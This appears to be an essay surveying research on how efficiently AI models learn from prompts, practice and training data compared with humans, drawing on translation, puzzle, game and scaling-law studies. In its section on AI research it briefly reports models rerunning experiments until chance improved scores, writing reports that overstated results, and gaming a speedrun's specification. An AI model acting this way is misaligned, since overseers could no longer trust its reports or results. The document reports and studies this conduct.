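Machine Translation from One Book (Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can translate Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua with almost no presence on the web. The model receives a linguist's grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 translated sentences, materials that *Cartridges* (2025) describes in detail, and must then translate new sentences. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model in 2023 scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

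Models have since roughly caught up by this measure. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports these scores for GPT-4.1:

| Materials in the prompt | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.4 |
| Grammar only | 44.7 |
| Translated sentences only | 56.7 |
| Both | 58.2 |

The human scores are a rough measure, because the test sets contain only 50 short, easy sentences and the person may have learned from them during the test. Still, GPT-4.1 evidently had very little ability in Kalamang beforehand and got most of its skill from the prompt.

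The grammar added only 1.5 points to the score from the translated sentences alone, a gain within the margin of error. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) had already separated the book's example sentences from its explanations and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. This limits models in practical work, where a manual often explains a rule once and leaves the reader to apply it to cases unlike any example. The 2025 paper also tested Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad. Native speakers preferred the fluency of the model's translations over a native speaker's less than 15% of the time.

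Models do better when someone has chosen the examples so that a solver can work out the rules from them, as in the International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants infer the rules of real languages. *The IOL-AI Challenge* gave models the 2026 problems, which they could not have seen before, and members of the official jury marked the answers as they would a contestant's. Claude Opus 4.8 earned the equivalent of a gold medal. The same model scored about 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games that ordinary people can learn. Scores on those games are therefore a poor guide to what a model can learn from text.

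### Unfamiliar programming languages

Models handled Cangjie adequately once they had a manual and a compiler, but they solved very few problems in the esoteric languages. The models that Sharma and Chopra tested solved only problems from the easiest of four levels, which includes adding two numbers, whether they had documentation alone or documentation and three worked examples. They solved none in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier test on Pyth, a compact relative of Python, where worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. A few examples seem to help most when the model can relate them to something it has already learned.

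Most languages that companies actually use resemble older ones, so Cangjie is probably the better guide to performance at work. But Shen and colleagues point out that their method depends on a well-organised manual and useful error messages. They also kept the problems algorithmically simple to isolate the language learning. An old in-house system may have a badly outdated manual and error messages that few employees understand.

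Models also differ widely in this ability. *LLM Benchmark 2026* (2026), a small test on a personal website, asked 16 models to write programs in an invented language that translates back into Python. Scores ranged from 0.7% to 88%.

### Knowledge found only in the documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of learning from documents. Experts wrote 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some of the material is fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country. Some alters real facts, and some is too new or obscure to be well covered in a model's training data. In one case, the model reads the technical documentation of a drone delivery system and has to turn an operator's requests into exact commands. Each set averages 10,400 tokens, and about half of the tasks build on earlier ones.

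Dou and colleagues tested ten models on tasks that relied on information in supplied documents. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A model tested without the documents solved under 1%. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or reasoning about a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues found that models often failed because they ignored something in the documents.

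Strict marking may explain part of the low scores. Tasks have an average of 16.6 marking criteria, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would meet all of them on only 25% of tasks. A professional might accept some answers that fell short, though one ignored clause in a legal judgment or a safety procedure can make an answer useless. The results also date from February 2026, and today's models are much stronger.

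### Practice without improvement

People learn much of a job by doing it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether AI models also improve with practice, using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The models received the rulebook, a card list and a map, and played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted, so they had good reason to experiment early.

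GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement and stayed far below an experienced player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. A central skill is avoiding "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards. The experienced player took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The models also experimented little with their starting cards, although Epoch AI estimates that the best selection can score twice as much as the worst. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, but a later, more specific guide helped more.

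GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had also failed at ARC-AGI-3, so their results on the abstract games match their results on the more complicated Earthborne Rangers. Testing whether the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3 improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers would be more informative. That game takes a person two to four hours to play, and a bad choice at the start may do no visible harm until much later, whereas the effect of an action in an ARC-AGI-3 level is usually visible at once.

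### Five uses of one rule

An employee who has learned a firm's refund policy has to apply it, explain it to customers and notice when a colleague has broken it. ARC puzzles test only the equivalent of applying it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the example pairs from 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and tested five other uses of each rule:

- writing the rule as a program
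- judging whether new pairs of grids obey it
- inventing a new pair that obeys it
- repairing a pair that breaks it
- working back from an output grid to a possible input.

The models produced the correct output grid for 63–89% of the puzzles, but managed all five other uses for only 21–58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they managed all five for 1–8%. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 was 24 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 at producing the correct grid, but level with it on the combined test.

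Part of the drop occurs because passing several tests is harder than passing one. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues made a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had initially passed in every way. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared even if the use had stayed the same, because the model was unreliable in general.

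The models' answers were also inconsistent. When a model had written a correct program for a public puzzle but got another use wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. But each use took place in a fresh session, so the model had to infer the rule again from the examples and may have inferred a different one. Running all five uses in a single session would distinguish the two explanations.

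The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and no outside group of people has taken the test. But the test does show that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has a rule it can use flexibly, which is a reason to expect models to be less reliable at work than their ARC scores suggest.

### Keeping what was learned

Most ARC tests also end as soon as the system has solved the puzzle. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures whether remembering earlier puzzles helps a system with later ones. The system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, each of which returns at intervals with new grids. It starts each puzzle with no examples and gets one penalty point for each example it requests, one for each wrong answer, and 16 for a puzzle it never solves. After the 200 puzzles, the system stops learning and takes two tests, one with new puzzles based on the same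 25 rules and one with 100 new rules. The result is the share of penalty points it avoids compared with an identical system whose memory is wiped before every puzzle.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| What the system kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The examples it had requested | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
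| Changed weights | 57% | 29% |

Only training the weights measurably improved performance on new rules. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler set-up. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had learned to use the harness and had also become better at the puzzles. The training required a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, to show Qwen what to do in the situations Qwen had reached. Attempts to train Qwen without such a teacher failed.

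The notes failed partly because of how the harness selected them. GLM, using the same harness, wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness displayed only six entries and chose them before the next puzzle was known. The right rule was therefore available on only 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, test and store a program for each rule, it saved 74% on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on new ones. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, showed the same pattern in three harnesses.

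This looks like the difference between keeping good records and gaining expertise. An employee who only kept good records would handle the second refund dispute faster than the first, but would face the first warranty dispute as a beginner. The result may not hold for the strongest models, which Lenton and colleagues did not test. The new rules also came from the same family of puzzles as the old ones, so the study shows only that the successful method improves learning within a domain.

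*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies written knowledge in more practical work, such as editing spreadsheets, fixing software bugs and answering clinicians' questions. A "skill" here is a procedure, checklist or piece of code that an agent loads before it starts. Most of the methods it compares let the agent practise, look at what went wrong and revise the skill, for up to 20 rounds.

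Six methods on six benchmarks produced 36 skills, of which 21 improved results on the training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 of the 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent did worse than with no skill. One revision replaced an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one with an instruction to always create one. This raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5.

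Some loss is likely even without such mistakes, because the 21 skills were selected for doing well in training, and some had probably been lucky. The test sets were also small, with 17 to 40 tasks each. But the harmful instructions were clearly overgeneralised from too few examples. Piao and colleagues got better results by keeping only general advice on how to write a skill and having the model write a new one for each task. Their method scored highest on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, although it also let the agent check its output and retry once.

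### Known domains and checkable answers

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation gives two conditions for automating a domain: the base model has enough knowledge, and there is exact feedback on answers. These conditions may explain why models are so much better at some work than at other work.

Mathematics meets both conditions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Although the proof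 was new, mathematicians have written about prime numbers for centuries, and Lean can check a step without waiting for a human expert. The proof shows that a system working with a mathematician can do outstanding original work without learning as efficiently as people do, but it is little evidence of how quickly the same system would learn a domain with few texts and no checker.

The lack of feedback elsewhere would matter less if training in mathematics and programming improved other abilities too. The evidence is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. In a controlled experiment on one model with only mathematical training data, gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other domains, whereas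 training on worked solutions often damaged other abilities. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning in other domains improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, but that logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables needed training of their own. This supports the Foundation's first condition, though both studies used models much weaker than today's.

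The Foundation's own games are harder to reconcile with its claim. GPT-6 Astra mastered hidden games whose mechanics differed from the public ones, so it can't have known those games in advance. Its general knowledge of puzzle games might have been enough, but unless somebody specifies beforehand how much knowledge is enough, one can explain any success afterwards by saying that the model knew the domain and any failure by saying that it didn't.

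### Research as the hard case

Research is a demanding test because the answer should not be in the training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

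Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous count. It also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no meaningful improvement, and the full report on the experiment, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), puts the method's gain at 2% of SDPO's. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

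Both of the Foundation's conditions seem to hold here, since the models know a great deal about machine learning and the task had a numerical score. The conditions are therefore not sufficient for success. The task lacked quick, reliable feedback. Training runs for a language model are slow, and random variation can hide a small improvement or be mistaken for one. With a limited budget, a researcher has to choose a few promising experiments and learn a lot from each.

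Models do better when each trial is quick. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible, with each run taking seconds. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record, but it also tended towards specification gaming, which means following the rules literally while defeating their purpose.

Weak generalisation from few experiments is only one possible explanation of the Epoch AI result. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still failed to match it, as did Fable 5 when given the text, so part of the difficulty is in carrying out a known idea. The human standard is also unusually high, because SDPO is a published success and the comparison leaves out human ideas that failed. Another research team with the same budget might have fallen short too. Finally, a single invention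 is a small sample for judging research in general.

Other tests suggest the same thing, with similar uncertainty about the cause. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses a July 2026 experiment in which agents working on questions from unpublished papers could do the engineering but lacked creativity and judgment. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) scores models on 45 AI research tasks by how much of the gap they close between a working baseline and a perfect result. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. A perfect result, such as zero error, may be impossible on some tasks, so these figures don't show how far the models are from a good human researcher.

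The failures may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye likewise say that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. Neither finding shows whether the models have become better at learning or were trained more broadly, since AI companies have strong reasons to train their models on AI research.

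## How much less data do humans need, and why?

Estimates of how much less data people need than AI systems differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things as a person's data. The ratio of AI data to human data is usually very large for total training data, but it is smaller for the data needed to adapt to a new task, and varies a lot from task to task.

### Language

Patel's estimate of 200 million words by adulthood works out to about 2,000 words an hour, assuming 18 years with 16 waking hours a day. Samuel Knoche's post on the online forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), puts the largest training sets of open models at about 40 trillion tokens. If a token counts as a word, that is 200,000 times Patel's estimate.

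The number of words children hear is uncertain. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) says that they hear 100,000 to 1 million a month. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to 1 billion by age 13, which would put the ratio of a language model's training data to a child's between 40,000 and 400,000. The ranges in *Baby Scale* (2026) allow a ratio anywhere from 10,000 to a million.

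Counting what people see and feel changes the ratio much more. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Knoche instead counts bits from the optic nerves, which have about a million fibres each, with each fibre carrying about 10 bits a second. Both eyes see much the same scene, so Knoche counts them as 1.2 eyes, which gives 12 million bits a second. A token of text has about four characters, each carrying about one bit of information.

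| What counts as the person's data | Person | Model | Model's data relative to the person's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words by adulthood | 200 million | 40 trillion tokens | 200,000 times as much |
| All senses by adulthood (Patel) | about 100 billion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 400 times as much |
| Vision by age 12 (Knoche) | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | one fifteenth as much |

The last row favours the model. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that raw sensory data is extremely repetitive. Someone looking at a computer screen receives millions of bits a second and learns nothing from most of them. Gwern estimates that an image contains a few hundred or a few thousand tokens' worth of content. At 250 tokens for every waking second, a 12-year-old would have seen about 50 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range. The AI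 safety researcher Steven Byrnes also pointed out, in reply to Knoche, that models train on images, which the table leaves out.

### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and other versions of this comparison use 30 hours. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours is 600 miles. Knoche says Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla customers have driven 10 billion using the company's supervised driving software.

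| What counts as the teenager's experience | Waymo's fleet | Tesla's fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours of practice | 330,000 times as much | 17 million times as much |
| 16 years of waking life | 70 times as much | 3,600 times as much |

The second row compares the teenager's 93,000 waking hours with the fleets' miles, converted into hours at the same speed. Patel says the teenager has needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data, even counting earlier life. That fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

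A fleet's mileage is a poor measure of its training data, because much of it comes from cars that could already drive, and most miles contain nothing new. A driverless car also has to meet a higher standard than a new driver. Teenagers who have just passed a test crash more often than experienced drivers, but a company that wants to remove the driver needs a system at least as safe as an experienced driver. Reaching that level depends on rare events, which take many miles to encounter.

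### The dispute over what the gap means

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models, so making the models larger will not bring them to human data efficiency. Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager has had 16 years of general training before the first driving lesson, whereas many of the networks in such comparisons start from random weights. AI companies have also had little reason to save data, since text was plentiful and small models are cheap to run. Knoche expects familiar methods to close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more compute.

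Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving practice with a fleet's mileage is unfair, but still thinks the brain is much more sample-efficient than existing neural networks. Byrnes grants that describing the brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters is coherent, but thinks it is wrong because brains keep learning throughout life and their circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. Knoche accepts that a few ideas are still missing but doubts that they will be exotic. The two therefore disagree mostly about how different the missing methods are from current ones and how much computing power those methods will need.

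### Knowledge from earlier life

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on familiar cues. They made a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it to hide particular cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 new players and did not explain the goal to them.

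| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as spikes as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
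| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Two broader expectations mattered more than knowing what a key is for: that things that stand out are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the average may understate how hard that version was.

Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a simpler version of their main game, which the agent couldn't solve. People finished the simpler game in about 3,000 actions and the agent in about 4 million. With unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500 actions, while the agent still needed about 4 million. In further tests, the agent slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network is built to treat things that look alike in the same way.

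Hiding the visual cues made people about 11 times slower, which is far less than the thousandfold gap between people and the agent. However, the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

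Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people assumed a princess was the goal, went straight to her, and missed the hidden rewards nearby. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program given some of the assumptions that people bring to games. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that some of them move or chase others, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that the player wins or loses when all the objects of some kind are gone. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, so identifying the right one takes about 125 bits. EMPA looks for the rules that best explain what it has observed,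 and deliberately brings together objects whose interaction it has not yet seen.

A study compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured block. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and never finished the rest.

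Suitable assumptions can therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of a thousand or more, at least in simple games. But we can learn little from this result about how a neural network could acquire such assumptions. EMPA received each game as a list of objects and positions, so it never had to learn to recognise objects in images, and its assumptions came from the language in which the games were written. EMPA also had to use its assumptions to guide its exploration. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed about as often as DDQN.

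Earlier learning may also speed up later learning in childhood. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* reports that children learn more from each additional unit of language than from the one before, but language models don't, even when trained on speech addressed to children. This supports Patel's idea of a different curve. But the acceleration could also come from children's brains maturing, or from the great deal of experience that transcripts of their speech don't record.

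### The senses

Patel and Byrnes both argue that the amount of sensory data doesn't explain human efficiency, because people born blind receive much less of it but are just as intelligent as others, apart from tasks that need sight. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people, and believes that sight and hearing account for more than 99.5% of the data reaching the brain. If so, a deafblind 12-year-old has received at most about 1.2 × 10^13 bits, or one thirteenth of the information in Knoche's 40 trillion tokens.

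This is a good argument against data volume as the explanation, but the percentages are disputed. Knoche guesses that the other senses together might supply about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would lose only about half. Touch and movement could also teach a child most of what sight does about objects, space and cause. The content of sensory experience might therefore matter a great deal even if the amount of data doesn't.

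Patel goes further and says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful for a child whose family signs all day.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern writes that training AI models on several kinds of data has not much changed how fast they improve with more data, and that he knew of no case in which training on robot data had helped with other tasks. The kind of data can still matter for particular tasks, which may explain why Acuaviva and colleagues' video model learned mazes from far fewer examples than a language model did.

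### Evolution and the genome

Another common reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters and so worth two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for the largest ones, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, more than 6,000 times as much. The genome is therefore far too small to hold such a model's weights, and Patel notes that only 1–2% of it codes for proteins.

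But a useful prior can be much smaller than that. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact take up very little space but made a large difference. *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, a post on a personal blog, also argues that the genome is a poor guide to what a child brings to learning, because it directs a process of growth that also depends on the body and its surroundings.

Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, but holds that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime. If evolution found a better way to learn, people are on a different curve, so this explanation supports Patel's argument more than it undermines it. It is also fairly encouraging for AI developers, because they might discover a compact learning method too. According to Gwern, though, the learning rules that researchers have modelled on the brain have so far done no better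 than backpropagation, the standard way to adjust a network's weights.

### Planning and innate rewards

Someone who knows how a game works can pursue a new goal in it almost at once, such as losing as quickly as possible. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that this flexibility is hard to explain unless people plan with a model of the game. Knoche considers planning with such a model the main thing missing from language model training, and points to EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer as systems that needed less real experience because they used a learned world model.

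Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as practice too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained on 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important when comparing it with a person. People don't have time to imagine that many games, and they take in little else while imagining them. Only real attempts matter to a company whose robot breaks plates, but finding out whether brains have a better learning method requires counting imagined attempts as well. A world model then explains less of the gap between humans and machines.

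Innate rewards could also make experience more informative. Patel cites his podcast guest Adam Marblestone, who suggested that the most important result of evolution was determining what the brain should learn to pursue. The best evidence concerns curiosity. Knoche cites agents rewarded for novelty that have beaten the human reference on all 57 games in the full Atari set, including some with very rare rewards.

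But curiosity alone does not make an agent efficient. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, an agent with a curiosity reward solved a game that a standard agent did not come close to solving in 10 million steps, though it still took over a thousand times as many actions as people did. Rewards also do not explain generalisation. In an example from *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, a child who has touched a hot stove is then careful with candles and irons, which requires some understanding of heat.

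The same post argues that children learn quickly because they run their own experiments, such as dropping a spoon to see what happens. Gwern doubts this because children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit just to hear the sound effects.

### The size of the brain

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Nobody knows whether one connection is equivalent to one parameter, but if it is, the brain is 20 times the size of Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model.

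To work out how much data a larger model would save, Patel uses the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little data.

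Start with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can increase N by 1% and reduce D by 1% at no extra cost. At the best split, this exchange no longer lowers the loss, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With infinitely many parameters, the size penalty vanishes, and the data penalty can grow to that total without raising the loss. If D′ is the amount of data now needed, then

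B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The answer depends only on the two exponents, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) re-estimated from the original training runs. The last column applies the same reasoning to a model with 20 times as many parameters.

| Estimate | α | β | Data saved with infinite parameters | Data saved with 20 times as many |
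| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold | 4.1-fold |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2-fold | 3.8-fold |

Patel rounds the saving to about tenfold. If the gap in language data is 200,000-fold, even infinite size would leave more than 20,000-fold unexplained.

The saving in data is greater for models that are kept small so that they take less compute to run. Developers train some of these on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal model. The exponents from *Chinchilla Scaling* imply that a model with infinitely many parameters would need about 160 times less data to reach the same loss as one of these small models.

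This supports part of Knoche's explanation of self-driving cars. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many connections, so Tesla may have to make up for a small network with more miles of driving data. But the exponents come from text and could be different for driving.

### Can the law be trusted that far?

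This calculation assumes an infinitely large model, so it extends the Chinchilla law far beyond the data used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the law's constants hardly depend on how parameters are counted. But Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four sets of training runs and found that very different constants can fit the same runs equally well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

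The shape of the formula is also an assumption. An earlier law from OpenAI adds the two penalties together first and then raises the sum to a power:

L = (A/N^(α_N/α_D) + B/D)^α_D

The same derivation now gives a saving of 1 + α_D/α_N, which is only about twofold if the exponents are similar. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much data a new training method saves at unlimited model size, and also finds that the estimate varies substantially with the scaling law chosen.

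In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to Patel's thought experiment. They limited models to 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person takes in by adulthood, and set no limit on computing. With standard settings, the largest models overfitted the text and did worse than smaller ones, which the Chinchilla law does not allow for. Penalising large weights much more heavily fixed this, and the loss then fell as models grew, with an exponent of 1.02 compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla law. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the best combination needs 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe.

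The limit at infinite size therefore depends on how developers train the model, and the Chinchilla law describes only one way. This is a weakness in Patel's argument, though a fivefold gain is still tiny compared with the gap. Gwern suggests that brains are huge networks that learn from little data at very high learning rates, which makes them memorise little and generalise well, but rates this idea "unlikely". Testing it would require training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

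*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) comes closest to describing a different curve. It derives the data exponent from statistics of the language and suggests that a broad class of architectures shares it. It leaves open whether an undiscovered class of learners may have a larger exponent, in which case their advantage would grow with every additional token. People could be such learners, or they could have the same exponent and a much smaller B.

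Another problem is that the scaling law measures how well a model predicts text, and people are bad at this. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people can. Patel's calculation holds loss constant at a level no person reaches, so it can't be used to estimate how much data a model would need to match a person's other abilities. Larger models also tend to gain more from examples in the prompt, so increasing a model's size might reduce the data it needs to adapt to a new task by much more, or much less, than it reduces the data it needs for pretraining.

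### What an educated learner needs

Patel's most relevant argument is that even after pretraining, which is comparable to a person's education, a model still needs a great deal of data to learn each new skill. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. This argument doesn't depend on evolution, the senses or the size of the brain.

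Knoche replies that a strong language model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. In Knoche's examples the model learns from the prompt, while in Patel's its weights change. The gap between how much data humans and models need depends heavily on which kind of learning a task requires.

Language models can learn from as little data as people when the relevant material fits in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games in about half as many actions as people, and language models have roughly matched a person who learned Kalamang from the same book. But having everything in the prompt is not always enough, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not clearly improve at Earthborne Rangers with practice. Models usually need much more data than people when they have to learn a skill by updating their weights. Chargeishvili's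 small model needed 4,633 examples to learn FORM, and few physicists would study that many programs before writing a useful one.

Driving is one of the skills that a model has to learn in its weights, and Byrnes proposes a fairer way to compare humans and machines on it. A general-purpose learning method would first get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing method would become a human-level driver this way, because if one could, Waymo and Tesla would have chosen this much easier route.

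Knoche doubts that it would be easier, partly because the resulting network might not fit in a car. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock would be 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. Such a network would match people in total training data, but Byrnes's test is about adaptation data, and neither Byrnes nor Knoche names a system that has passed it.

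## Is training becoming more data-efficient?

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling quickly for years. This doesn't show that models are learning from less data, because compute efficiency and data efficiency can move in opposite directions. Still, people often infer one from the other, and some combine the two in one term. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, for instance, defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Data efficiency has risen a lot in small experiments, but AI companies don't publish how much text their leading models train on, so outsiders can't tell whether it has risen in those models too.

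### Less computing for the same result

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability, C, and related it to the computing used in training:

C = k × ln F + b

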